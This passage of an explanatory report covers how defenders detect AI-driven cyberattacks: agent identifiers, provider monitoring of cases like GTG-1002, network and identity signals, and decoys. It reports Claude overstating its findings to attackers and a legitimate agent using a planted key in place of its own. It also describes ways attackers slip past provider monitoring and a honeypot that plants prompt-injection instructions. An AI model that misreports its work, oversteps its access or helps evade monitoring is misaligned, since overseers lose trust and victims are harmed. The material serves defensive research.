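Web Bot Auth provides much less than Mittelsteadt and colleagues ask for. It identifies the service that runs an agent, so everyone who uses the same AI assistant may appear under one name at the pump company's portal. If one user's agent misbehaves, the company has to either tolerate it or block everyone who uses that assistant. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes a remedy called the Hashed User ID, which lets a site act against a single account behind a shared agent. A new coalition is also taking agent identity to the IETF, but it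 has not named its members.

Identity schemes are more complete inside companies. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives each of an organisation's agents its own identity. It became generally available in April 2026, according to *General Availability* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's release note. Each agent can have a human sponsor who is responsible for it, and the software can automatically transfer the sponsorship if that person changes jobs or leaves. Administrators can block sign-ins from agents that the system rates as high-risk, and the scheme also works for agents hosted on Amazon's and Google's clouds. Microsoft is now moving the agent registry into Agent 365, its control panel for managing agents, which became generally available in May 2026.

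The pump company could use Entra to track its own agents. An agent from a supplier would be harder to track, because both companies would need to read the same format and trust the same issuer. In May 2026 Mittelsteadt and colleagues found dozens of incompatible frameworks and no clear frontrunner. Payment companies have added more, including Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which Akamai's *Bot Management for the Agentic Era* lists among the new ways to verify shopping agents.

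Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, is somewhat more reassuring. She names eight standards bodies working on AI, but found less direct duplication than one might expect between the two she compared, the IETF and the World Wide Web Consortium. If she is right, a small company's main problem will be fitting together several partial standards.

AI companies also have little reason to issue identifiers that nobody checks, and websites have little reason to check for them while few agents carry them. To encourage adoption, Mittelsteadt and colleagues would start with critical infrastructure, especially finance and healthcare, where regulators already set security rules and could require identifiers from outside agents. They would also offer grants or tax credits, because many hospitals and smaller operators could not easily pay for the new systems.

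### Why an identifier doesn't settle the matter

Under Web Bot Auth, a valid signature shows that someone who holds the right key signed the request. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised its request. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, compares this to knowing who is knocking without knowing whether to open the door. Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest clients that want websites to recognise them, and nothing in it prevents an agent from abandoning one web address and setting up another.

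A missing identifier is also weak evidence that an agent is hostile, and how weak depends on how many honest agents carry one. Suppose that 1,000 agents visit the supplier portal in a month and ten of them are hostile. If no agents carry identifiers, an investigator who picks one at random has a 1% chance of finding a hostile one. If 10% of the honest agents carry identifiers and the investigator looks only at the agents without them, the chance rises to 1.1%. If 90% of the honest agents carry them, only 99 honest agents remain alongside the ten hostile ones, and the chance is about 9%.

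Even then, ten out of eleven unidentified agents are innocent, so blocking them all would turn away a lot of legitimate business. The pump company might instead limit how fast they can make requests and log them more closely. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest a similar graded response and list other warning signs, such as an agent that registers repeatedly or a sudden change in the share of visitors without identifiers.

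An agent that an attacker runs on its own model will usually be unidentified, because there is no AI company to issue it a credential.

Renting a model does not change this much. With a framework such as ARTEX, the AI company's servers only select the next step, and the attacker's own machines run the hacking tools that carry it out. The requests that reach the pump company come from those machines, so the AI company has no chance to sign them. Identifiers are therefore most useful against the misuse of agents that run on a provider's or an employer's systems, like the hospital's.

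Sites also have nothing to attach an identifier to when an agent works through a person's own browser, because the agent looks like that person. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for managers of public services and established businesses, warns that a service may see an ordinary logged-in customer even when software is doing the clicking. He advises organisations to check credentials where they exist and to limit the actions themselves, such as by capping spending or requesting fresh confirmation before anything irreversible. Those limits work whether a person or software is acting. The pump company, for example, might prevent any supplier account from downloading more than a few records a day.

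Attackers can also steal identifiers or change them often. A stolen one is particularly awkward, because defenders will have learned to trust it.

### What the AI provider can see

The provider of a hosted model sees each prompt and reply, and knows which account sent the request. It also sees the tool calls, which are the commands the model asks other software to run, and any results that software sends back. Over days or weeks, it can see one account, or a group of related accounts, doing the same thing to one organisation after another.

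Suppose someone tells an AI agent to break into a pump manufacturer's systems and obtain its customer records. The manufacturer might record 300 failed logins from an unfamiliar server. The AI provider might have the instruction itself, the list of passwords to try, the agent's summary of what worked, and similar instructions for 20 other manufacturers. But the provider, unlike the manufacturer, doesn't know whether the manufacturer hired this person to test its defences.

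*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 banned accounts that Anthropic had found through a mixture of automated checks and human investigation. It gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on who the user appeared to be, how much the model had helped, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. It adds the three parts instead of multiplying them, so that a user who built working malware would still get a substantial score even if Anthropic knew of no victim.

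Individual requests were poor indicators of danger. Most of the accounts (69%) had used Claude to develop tools such as malware, and the most and least dangerous users made many of the same common requests. What users did after breaking in was a better indicator. Only 54 accounts had used Claude to move between machines inside a network, and their average score was 56, compared with 47 for the whole group.

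The account with the maximum score of 100 belonged to GTG-1002, the Chinese state-sponsored group. It had used 30 attack techniques, compared with a median of 16, but dozens of medium-risk accounts had used at least as many. It stood out because it connected the techniques into one continuous operation that Claude ran largely by itself. Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic is therefore developing ways to detect long sequences of autonomous steps, in addition to checking requests one at a time.

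We can't judge from this analysis how well Anthropic detects attackers, because it covers only accounts that had already been caught, and we would also need to know how many attackers were missed. From the caught accounts, Guru and colleagues chose those with enough detail to classify. The share with medium or higher risk rose from about a third in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, but they note that improved detection may explain part of the rise.

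Providers can block some requests as they arrive. On its most capable models, Anthropic automatically stops activity such as ransomware development and mass theft of data. Much security work is harder to judge, because defenders and attackers need the same help. Anthropic sends the riskier such requests through a verification programme, which lets defenders keep using the models for their work.

### GTG-1002

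Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case of a provider catching an offensive agent. In mid-September 2025 the company detected suspicious activity that it later attributed, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

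The attackers built a framework that connected Claude to freely available security tools. An operator named a target, and several copies of Claude explored the target's systems, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences.

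Anthropic estimated from the pace, volume and pattern of the requests that Claude did 80–90% of the work. In one sequence it describes, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting the contents of a database, and the operator spent five to 20 minutes deciding what to take. People made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign, according to Anthropic's shorter public account.

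At the peak, Claude received thousands of requests, often several per second. The shorter account at first gave the rate as thousands per second, which Anthropic corrected the next day.

Anthropic says little about how it noticed the campaign. The operators' cover story worked for a while, but eventually "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection". Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* adds that the company's monitoring had flagged patterns typical of automated task sequences. In both accounts, repetition exposed the attackers, as we would expect from the mathematics of detection.

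The investigation took ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, informed affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Its investigators used Claude extensively to get through the large amount of data.

They could also study the operators' habits. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein also mentioned overlaps with the infrastructure of earlier Chinese groups, and evidence that he could not disclose.

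Detection had mixed results in this case. Anthropic exposed attacks on about 30 organisations by investigating one customer's activity, which no single target could have done from its own logs. But the attackers had already broken into some of those organisations. Anthropic gives no starting date for the campaign, so outsiders can't work out how long it went unnoticed.

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained on LinkedIn that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the addresses and file details that would let other organisations check whether the same group had attacked them. He added that the techniques were standard and that existing products already detect them. Klein replied that Anthropic had given indicators to companies and research laboratories under sharing agreements, and preferred not to publish them. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited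 Anthropic for coming forward but wanted to know which tasks AI had actually accelerated, how often people had stepped in and how reliable Claude's work had been.

Others doubted the figure of 80–90%. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, told Live Science that the operation looked like a hybrid, with AI coordinating the work under human direction. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found much of the account plausible but probably overstated. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator alarmed by the report that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him, The Stack reported.

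Anthropic's own account supports some of this scepticism. Claude often exaggerated its findings, and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work or secrets that turned out to be public, so the operators had to check its results. Klein said that people had built the framework, and that this had been the hardest part. He also estimated that the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without Claude.

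The exact percentage of the work that Claude did matters less for defenders than the missing dates and indicators. Whatever the percentage, the requests passed through Anthropic's systems, where the company could examine them. But without knowing how long the attackers had been active, nobody outside the company can tell whether it caught the campaign early or late.

### Where provider monitoring fails

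Anthropic acknowledged in the same report that it could see only the use of Claude. An attacker who splits a task among several providers' models can evade each provider's checks, because each may see too little of the work to recognise it as an attack. Attackers already combine models. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a campaign against the Mexican government that used both Claude and an OpenAI model. Providers could see more of such a task if they shared alerts.

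Open-weight models are a more basic problem. Their developers publish the complete model for anyone to download, so an attacker can run one privately and no provider sees the prompts. These models used to be much weaker than the best commercial ones, which gave attackers a reason to use commercial models and risk being monitored. That reason is weakening for at least some tasks. In April 2026 the developer of GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, reported that the model had scored higher than Claude 4.6 on CyberGym, a test of skill at analysing software flaws.

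Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it strange that GTG-1002 had used Claude. She told CyberScoop that if she were a Chinese state hacker, she would probably build something in-house, because the big American AI companies are so well equipped to notice misuse. She wondered whether the group had wanted publicity. Her theory is speculative, but it raises the possibility that provider monitoring mostly catches attackers who don't mind being noticed or haven't thought about it.

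Later evidence suggests that many attackers still use monitored models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, run by attackers ranging from Russian spies to criminals who extort companies over stolen data. By then, GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker that Anthropic investigated, and public frameworks such as PentAGI offer much of it ready-made. None of the cyber cases involved Anthropic's most capable models.

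Several of these attackers used someone else's account. A company that builds software on Claude connects to it with an API key, which works like a password for programs. Anyone who steals the key can send requests at the company's expense, and the activity appears under the company's name. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think-tanks entirely on stolen keys. In another case, criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group took a key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others, including a French retail chain. Anthropic says all the keys in these cases came from its customers' systems and that nobody had broken into its own.

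According to SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning*, Google found this access advertised on Russian- and Chinese-language marketplaces for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often shorter than a word).

Stolen keys mainly weaken the part of provider monitoring that relies on customer identity, and a customer's long record of honest business may even protect the thief. But the prompts still pass through the provider's systems, and a pump manufacturer that suddenly starts scanning political parties' websites should stand out against its past behaviour. Stolen keys also make eviction less effective, because disabling a key cuts off the legitimate customer, while an attacker with other keys can return within minutes. Customers can help by protecting their keys as carefully as the passwords to their own production systems, as Anthropic advises.

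Monitoring also requires a willing provider, and attackers who use ARTEX mostly choose DeepSeek's more permissive models. Better detection at Anthropic or OpenAI won't reveal those attackers, and may lead others to switch to DeepSeek's models.

### The privacy objection

To find attackers among millions of customers, a provider has to screen the innocent ones too. People put medical questions, unpublished research and company secrets into prompts. Security firms are especially exposed, because their prompts may describe vulnerabilities that a client hasn't yet fixed. If the provider stores prompts for later investigation, they become a target for theft, and a government might demand access to them for purposes unrelated to cyberattacks.

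Providers can make monitoring less intrusive by having software do most of the screening, so that people need to read only what it flags. They can also delete most records quickly and publish their findings without names, as Guru and colleagues did with the 832 accounts. But software that examines every prompt is still a form of surveillance, and it will flag some innocent customers. Quick deletion also makes it harder to connect sessions, and a campaign like GTG-1002's becomes visible only across many of them.

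Customers with strong privacy needs can avoid monitoring by running an open-weight model themselves, as attackers can. A stronger case for monitoring is that it can be selective. Few customers ever ask a model to scan a stranger's network, so a provider could log that kind of tool use in detail and record far less about everything else.

Agent identifiers raise a similar objection at the point of access. An identifier that stays the same across websites lets them track an agent, and perhaps its owner. The metadata can also expose commercial relationships. Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge that keeping it for investigations may conflict with European data protection law, which requires organisations to hold no more personal data than they need.

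*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that would let a website separate wanted from unwanted agents, and limit how many requests they make, without tying any request to a particular sender. This would answer much of the privacy objection and be enough for a site that only needs to control its traffic. But it would not have let the insurer connect the strange requests to Agent85CTQ, warn others about that agent or call the hospital.

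## What gives an offensive agent away inside a network?

An attacker who runs their own AI model and logs in with a stolen password may pass both points of access unnoticed. The agent then has to work inside the pump company's network, where it looks around, tries accounts, opens connections and copies data. If the company keeps logs, most of these actions will appear in them. Defenders can search the logs for known signatures, unusual behaviour on a machine, odd network traffic, misuse of accounts, and actions too fast for a person.

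### Signatures

Signature detection needs no idea of what is normal at the company, and a match with a past attack is usually worth investigating.

Microsoft found that the ARTEX framework sometimes transmits distinctive characteristics of its built-in hacking tools, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). Signature software that checks for those characteristics could catch an operator who runs an unmodified copy.

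Signatures fail when the details they match change. A file hash, for example, identifies one exact file, so changing a single character produces a different hash. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Google found current frameworks using language models to write single-use payloads, or code made for one attack. A hash taken from one victim's machine therefore doesn't help the next victim.

Some malware gets new instructions or new code while it runs. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite two examples from 2025. Russian state-sponsored attackers used LAMEHUG against Ukrainian targets, and it requested commands from a language model during the attack instead of carrying a fixed list. Google found PROMPTFLUX, which instructs Google's Gemini model to rewrite the malware's entire source code every hour, so a hash of that code would be out of date within the hour. Google described PROMPTFLUX as still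 in development or testing, so it is mainly evidence of what attackers want to build.

Malware that disguises itself in this way is decades old, but writing it used to take a specialist. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect it to become a default, which would also make campaigns harder to connect. Investigators linked Stuxnet, Duqu and Flame, three pieces of state malware, because they shared code. Agents that write fresh code for every target would leave fewer such links.

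Human attackers can exploit the same weakness. In an older exercise without AI, CISA staff attacked an organisation that looked mainly for "known-bad" activity. That focus made it harder for the defenders to detect the staff when they used other methods. CISA concluded that defenders should look for behaviour that gives attackers away whatever tools they use.

### Behaviour on machines

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on individual computers and records which programs start, which files they change and which connections they open. It compares this activity with known attack methods and with what is normal on that computer. The program that displays the pump company's supplier portal, for example, should only serve web pages. If it opens a command line and lists the computer's users, EDR software can flag this activity even if every program involved is legitimate.

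Agents give EDR software a lot to flag. They run many commands to find out where they are, and when a script fails they often rewrite it and try again. CISA also tells defenders to watch for disabled security tools, which it associates with these frameworks. Switching off the EDR software on a server stops its alerts, but the lost signal is a warning if another system checks for it.

How much an agent can do unnoticed depends on where the defender sets the threshold. Suppose one account at the pump company normally requests 12 customer records an hour, with a standard deviation of four, and the software raises an alert above 24. If the counts follow a bell curve, normal work sets off a false alarm about once a month. An agent that requests 2,000 records in an hour triggers the alert immediately. An agent that adds only four requests an hour triggers it about once every two days, and each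 alert looks like the false ones. The company could lower the threshold to 16, but it would get about four false alarms a day from this account alone.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to exploit this gap. Behavioural detection has worked against human intruders who use the administrative tools already on a machine, because they develop habits that defenders can learn. An agent may have no stable habits, and it may look like the AI agents that companies now use to run their own systems with the same tools. If the pump company's IT department has an agent that checks servers for faults all night, an intruder doing something similar will be harder to pick out.

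### Network traffic

Network sensors record which machines connect to each other, when, and how much data they send. Encryption hides the content of a connection but usually leaves these facts visible. Sensors can also record the names of outside servers that each machine looks up.

An agent that explores a network tends to contact many machines in a short time. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says current frameworks generate heavy traffic and interact with almost everything they find. CISA advises defenders to compare each system's outgoing traffic with its normal operations, because the frameworks may contact outside services while exploiting a flaw or stealing data.

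In @IT's *今は騒がしいAI攻撃もやがて「目立たなくなる」のか？*, Jerzy Kramarz of Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, advises defenders to watch a company's website for a jump in attempts to slip database commands into web forms, and for requests that come from scripts instead of ordinary browsers. He also wants companies to see more of the traffic between their own machines, because an intruder who has already got in will be moving between them.

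CISA's older exercise supports a stricter approach, where defenders list the connections they permit instead of the ones they forbid. It found that lists of forbidden activity mostly produce more noise than defenders can manage. The pump company could permit its supplier portal to contact the stock database and nothing else. Any connection from the portal to the directory server would then raise an alert, however slow it was and whatever tool made it. This approach works best for machines with a narrow job. A sales manager's laptop contacts new websites all day, so a list of permitted connections would either block her work or grow until it was useless.

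An agent can also reduce its traffic by sorting the stolen data on the victim's machine and sending out only the valuable part. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point to SparkCat, phone malware that read the text in people's photos and stole only the images containing recovery phrases for cryptocurrency wallets. An agent that took ten of the pump company's contracts would send about as much data as an employee emailing a customer.

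Malware such as PROMPTFLUX has to contact its language model, which can give it away. A database server has little reason to connect to an AI company, though an employee's laptop may do so every day. With ARTEX, the attacker's machines contact the model, so the victim's sensors record only the resulting commands. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that CrowdStrike found ARTEX's planning agents had consumed about 1.4 billion input tokens during a single intrusion. None of that processing would have been visible from inside the victim's network.

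### Identities and permissions

Every login attempt and every request for a file or a permission can leave a record of the account, the machine and the time. Defenders can compare these records with what each account usually does and with what its owner's job requires.

The largest published signal of this kind comes from Storm-0940, a China-aligned group that used ARTEX. In one attack on Microsoft 365 accounts, the group produced more than 151,000 failed sign-ins, with a peak of 2,900 a minute, so the attack must have lasted at least 52 minutes.

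Those failures came from password spraying, in which an attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts. Whether the defender notices depends on what the software counts. If an attacker tries two passwords on each of the pump company's 300 staff accounts, no account has more than two failures, which could easily be an employee mistyping a password. A count for the whole company shows 600 failures, but a count for each network address may show very few, because ARTEX users vary their addresses.

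Lohn's model gives the defender a separate chance to notice each failure, so 151,000 failures would make detection practically certain even if the chance of noticing each one were tiny. But if the company counts failures only by account, it will miss them all for the same reason, and further failures won't make detection more likely. Storm-0940 still went from initial targeting to privileged access in less than three hours.

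According to Infosecurity Magazine, the UK NCSC recommends monitoring for unusual behaviour and setting rate limits on accounts, logged-in sessions and the tokens that programs use to identify themselves. An attacker who switches network addresses but keeps using one account would still hit that account's limit.

Narrow permissions can produce signals too. CISA recommends giving program accounts access only to the resources they need. Suppose the supplier portal's account may read only stock levels. When an agent takes over that account and tries to read customer records, the database denies the request and logs the denial. If the account had broad rights, the same request would succeed and look ordinary.

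Identity signals are weakest when the attacker has a valid password and uses it as its owner might. A single successful login from a new address could come from an employee on a business trip. Sally Vincent of the security firm Exabeam argues that defenders can still notice unfamiliar tools, unusual access to data or a change in the amount of activity. An agent that needs only the data the employee normally opens may avoid all three.

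### Timing

ARTEX's 27 events in 23 seconds are too fast for a person who has to read each result before typing the next command, so defenders can set an alert for any staff account that works at that pace.

Agents stand out more clearly when defenders look at speed and variety together. High speed alone shows that a machine is acting, which is common inside a company. A backup program may open 10,000 files in a few minutes, but it repeats one operation. A human intruder does more varied work, but more slowly. Help Net Security describes ARTEX's bursts of varied requests, rapid retries and jumps between attack stages at machine speed. Google's security team now uses rules based on behaviour and volume to detect ARTEX.

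Timing is probably the easiest of these signals for an attacker to remove, because an operator can tell the agent to wait between actions. It will also become less distinctive as companies give more work to their own AI agents, whose activity is also fast and varied.

Speed can also help the attacker. If an agent can find a leaked key and steal data within five minutes, software that adds up an account's activity once an hour could raise an accurate alert only after the theft is over.

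### One intrusion at the pump company

Suppose an agent attacks the pump company at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, using a standard copy of a framework and without trying to hide. The company records activity on its machines, network and accounts. The table gives a rough judgement of which signals each action would produce.

| What the agent does | Signature | Machine behaviour | Traffic | Identity | Timing |
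|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans the supplier portal and tries 300 passwords | Likely | No | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Logs in with the one that works | No | No | No | Possible | No |
| Runs commands to learn about the portal's server | Possible | Likely | No | No | Likely |
| Asks the directory server for a list of every account | No | Possible | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Tries a stolen password on 40 other machines | No | Possible | Likely | Likely | Likely |
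| Logs in to the database as its administrator | No | No | Possible | Possible | No |
| Copies the customer records to an outside server | No | Possible | Likely | Likely | Possible |

The two successful logins, which the agent needs most, produce the weakest signals. Most of the alerts come from the searches and failed attempts around them. Lohn counts only failed attempts as chances to notice an attacker. These sensors do work best on failures, but exploration also gives the defender some chances that his formula leaves out.

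Detection rates rise when several sensors cover the same action. If three independent sensors each had a 20% chance of flagging it, at least one would do so 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). But sensors often depend on the same logs. If nobody has set up logging on the old supplier portal, the company loses most of the signals from the agent's first three actions, and its first good chance to detect the agent comes when the portal contacts the directory server. An intruder who controls a machine may also be able to delete its logs, so CISA advises companies to copy them to a separate system protected against tampering.

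If the agent waits several minutes between actions and looks up only the accounts it needs, it no longer triggers the timing alerts or most alerts that depend on counting. But the portal's connection to the directory server still stands out, because the portal has no reason to connect to it at all. Rules that flag actions a machine should never take therefore work better against such an agent than rules that flag too much activity.

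### Are agents noisy?

In May 2026, Mittelsteadt and colleagues expected agents to vary their behaviour too much for defenders to learn their patterns easily. They cited early research suggesting that agents leave some recognisable traces, but expected these to be harder to establish than the traces of conventional attacks.

In November the national agencies described behaviour that is much easier to spot. The UK NCSC said that the frameworks "trade stealth for speed", and Ireland's equivalent agency called them "fast and methodical", according to Help Net Security. The Irish agency thought the frameworks would probably touch decoys, and told defenders to look for large-scale automated reconnaissance. CISA told defenders to look for high-volume bursts of activity.

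The agencies' view is based on evidence from real intrusions. The 151,000 failed sign-ins and the 27 events in 23 seconds both measure framework activity. CrowdStrike also found familiar, fairly conspicuous methods at the nine organisations where it confirmed activity after the break-in: a hidden program for getting back in, password spraying and network scanning.

According to The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*, Microsoft reported on 1 October 2026 that AI had cut the time attackers need to steal data, find login details and get deeper into a network from days to minutes. The security firm Palo Alto Networks described one attacker who used AI to breach a company's network in under ten hours, work that it thought would have taken several people about two weeks. These findings show that attackers have become faster, but not that defenders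 notice them more often. An attacker who finishes in minutes may escape notice even while doing many suspicious things.

The opposing evidence supports IAPS mainly on signatures. PROMPTFLUX, single-use payloads and changing network addresses all make a list of past attacks less useful, but none of them hides what the attacker does after getting in. For example, a program that rewrites itself every hour still has to contact the directory server to get a list of accounts.

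An agent can also vary its choices and still produce much the same signals. In Erdem's test, GPT-4o-mini almost never repeated a sequence, but a defender with an alert for routine scanning wouldn't have needed to predict the sequence.

But the agencies' evidence has a serious bias. They mostly learn about intrusions that somebody has noticed, so any quiet agents will be missing from the sample. Google found the framework that turned security patches into attacks because it was on an exposed server, so that discovery didn't depend on how noisy the agent had been. We can't estimate how many quiet agents there are from a handful of such cases.

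Kramarz has a good explanation for the noise. He says most publicly reported agent attacks resemble penetration tests more than red-team exercises. Penetration testers try to find as many weaknesses as possible and have little reason to hide, whereas red teams have reason to hide because they are testing whether the client can detect a realistic attacker. ARTEX and several similar frameworks began as penetration-testing tools, and ARTEX does not conceal its activity by default. On this account, the noise comes from what the software was designed to do and could disappear if someone built or instructed agents to be stealthy.

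An agent's chance of being detected may also depend on its users' skill. Rohit Nambiar, who works on threat intelligence at Google, called the China-linked campaign against more than 200 organisations a warning shot from unsophisticated "skids", people who rely on tools that others have written. If he is right, even an attacker with state connections may be careless. Other groups could be more careful. Google found evidence that another China-linked group was building its own automated framework, probably for espionage, where staying hidden matters more than in extortion.

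For the public frameworks of late 2026, the agencies have the better evidence about behaviour, and IAPS was right that signatures are weak. Nobody has yet shown how well an intruder can blend in with a company's own AI agents. The two sides disagree less about the future than about the present, since the UK NCSC, Google and Kramarz all expect stealthier attacks.

### Controlled tests

An experiment could avoid the bias in evidence from real incidents, because the researchers would know about every attack, including those the defenders missed. But the best-known experiments so far have measured other things.

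The UK AI Security Institute built a cyber range, a simulated company network for testing attacks, that takes 32 steps to fully compromise. The best model completed all 32 steps in three of ten runs in April 2026 and six of ten in May. The range had no active defenders, and the Institute did not penalise models for actions that would have set off alerts.

Even a weak defender could change the results a great deal. Suppose a defender had a 5% chance of noticing each step and removed the agent immediately after noticing one. An agent that made no mistakes would get through all 32 steps unnoticed only 19% of the time (0.95³²), so a completion rate of 60% would fall to about 12%. Failed attempts along the way would reduce it further. The 5% detection rate is invented, and the range can't supply a real one. The agents also had no reason to be quiet, so we can learn little from their behaviour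 there about how they would act if alerts could end the attack.

Ensign InfoSecurity, a Singaporean security firm, looked at the stages of an attack separately in a test of ten AI models published in August 2026. All ten broke into the target system, a step Ensign called a "trivial task", but at least half then struggled to consistently steal login details and move between systems.

In those later stages, defenders can compare an account's behaviour with its normal use and watch traffic between machines. An agent that keeps failing there should produce many of the signals in the lower half of the table, but one that fails by giving up or pursuing the wrong idea might produce very few. The reported results cover how well the models attacked but not how many alerts a defender would have received.

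CISA's exercises included real defenders, but the attackers were human. In 2026, one organisation never flagged the testers while another caught their first attempt, which shows how much detection can vary between defenders. A test of offensive agents would therefore need to run the same agents against several defended networks. Human testers would also need to attack those networks for comparison, since an agent that goes unnoticed by a careless organisation may not be quiet.

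## Do decoys catch AI agents?

Most alerts from a real system need interpreting. A thousand queries from the pump company's supplier portal might come from an intruder or a badly written update. A decoy removes most of this doubt, because nobody at the company has a reason to touch it.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect decoys to have a false-alarm rate close to zero. A fake administrator password in an old configuration file, for example, might produce no false alarms all year. By contrast, an alert that goes off by mistake once a month on each staff account would produce about ten false alarms a day across 300 accounts.

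A decoy detects only agents that interact with it. A sensor on a customer database can record the theft itself, but a fake database beside it records nothing if the agent goes straight to the real one. Suppose a company adds five fake machines to a network of 60 real ones. An agent that tries a stolen password on 40 machines at random has a 99% chance of hitting at least one fake, while an agent that tries only three has a 22% chance.

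A decoy's location also affects how seriously to take a visit. Automated scanners contact every internet address they can find, so a decoy on the open internet gets suspicious visitors all day. The same decoy deep inside the company's network should get none, so a single visit there warrants an immediate response, even at night.

Decoys rely on the assumption that innocent users leave them alone, but companies' own AI agents may not. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) gave a legitimate agent the correct key to a records system. The agent opened a debugging page anyway, found a fake key there and used it instead of its own, so the defence cut it off. In another run, with a different model, the legitimate agent saw the bait and didn't use it. Two runs are too few to show how often this happens, but Ghifiardi sensibly recommends easily reversed responses, such as a 15-minute block.

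### Fake credentials, services and machines

Defenders have used bait since at least 1986, when Clifford Stoll used it to track a West German hacker who had broken into Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

The cheapest kind of decoy is a honeytoken, such as a fake password, key or document. It works best where an intruder will look for something useful. The pump company could put a fake database password in a file on the portal's server and raise an alert when anyone tries to log in with it.

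A fake service imitates one program, such as a remote login server, and answers a limited set of requests. Inside a network, it catches agents that scan for machines to attack. A full fake machine runs a real or nearly real operating system, which lets the defender watch an intruder work for hours. Researchers often put such machines on the internet to study attackers, while a company might place one among its real servers.

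More realistic decoys are more dangerous to run, because an intruder can do more with them. *SoK* (Bridges, Muñoz and Henriksson, 2025), a survey of the field, describes the hope that language models would remove this trade-off, since a model can invent a server's replies without a real server behind them.

*Honeyval*, a test framework presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, partly supports this hope. It tests AI hacking agents on imitations of 16 web applications. Agents spent much longer on decoys run by language models than on decoys that followed fixed rules, and even frontier models recognised the language-model decoys far less often. On average, the decoys also cost less to run than the agents attacking them. Some configurations that tried to disrupt the attacker kept it busy longer but gave the decoy away more often.

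### Telling an agent from a person or a script

A decoy alert shows that a visitor is probably hostile, but not whether it is a person, a script or an AI agent. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2025) of Palisade Research, an AI safety group, combined two tests to find out. They built their decoy from Cowrie, free software that imitates a server with SSH remote login.

The first test used instructions hidden in the login message, the output of common commands and some files. A script ignores such instructions because it doesn't process language, and a person is unlikely to obey strange text during a break-in. But a language model reads whatever the server returns and may mistake the instructions for part of its task. Some of the traps also included a simple factual question that only a visitor who understood the text could answer correctly. If the visitor complied, it received a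 further prompt to reveal its operator's instructions.

The second test was how fast the visitor replied. In Palisade's laboratory tests, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o typically answered within 1.7 seconds, while a person needs several seconds to read, think and type. Speed alone can't identify an agent, because most ordinary bots that visited the decoy were just as fast. Timing distinguishes agents from people after the text trap has ruled out scripts.

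Reworr and Volkov ran the decoy on ten internet addresses in several countries, gave some of them names suggesting sensitive government systems, and listed them on search engines that hackers use. In about three months, the decoy recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight possible AI agents. One of them followed the planted instructions with a median reply time of 1.7 seconds. Another also followed them but often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov thought it was probably a person.

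Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that by early 2026 the count had reached more than 21 million attempts and 14 possible agents, three of which had passed both tests.

These numbers show that AI agents were attacking servers on the open internet, but they are a poor measure of how many there were. One bot can make thousands of attempts, so eight in eight million isn't the share of attackers who used AI. The decoy attracted mostly opportunistic scanning, and an attacker targeting a particular bank would have no reason to visit it. An agent that ignored the planted text wouldn't have been counted. Newer models that reason at length before each step may take longer than 1.7 seconds to reply. The early-2026 count also predates ARTEX, which appeared in July, so it doesn't show how common agents have become since.

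### Horizon3's questionnaire

The most widely quoted result on AI and decoys comes from *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper by Prinos, Brush and Denton of the security firm Horizon3. The paper reports that 21 AI models fell for decoys 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human hackers.

The researchers showed each model 174 snapshots of the kind an attacker sees while exploring, such as lists of files and web server logs. Some lines contained real weaknesses, some contained traps, and others were harmless. The researchers asked the model to mark the lines it would attack and the lines that looked like traps. Each model responded to each snapshot three times, for a total of 10,962 responses. The human figure comes from an earlier study in which 47 people answered the same kind of questions.

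Every model marked traps for attack more often than the human average, at rates from 61% to 92%. The models often identified a trap in their written reasoning, and when they did, they still marked it for attack 73% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 identified 98% of the traps and marked 73% of them for attack.

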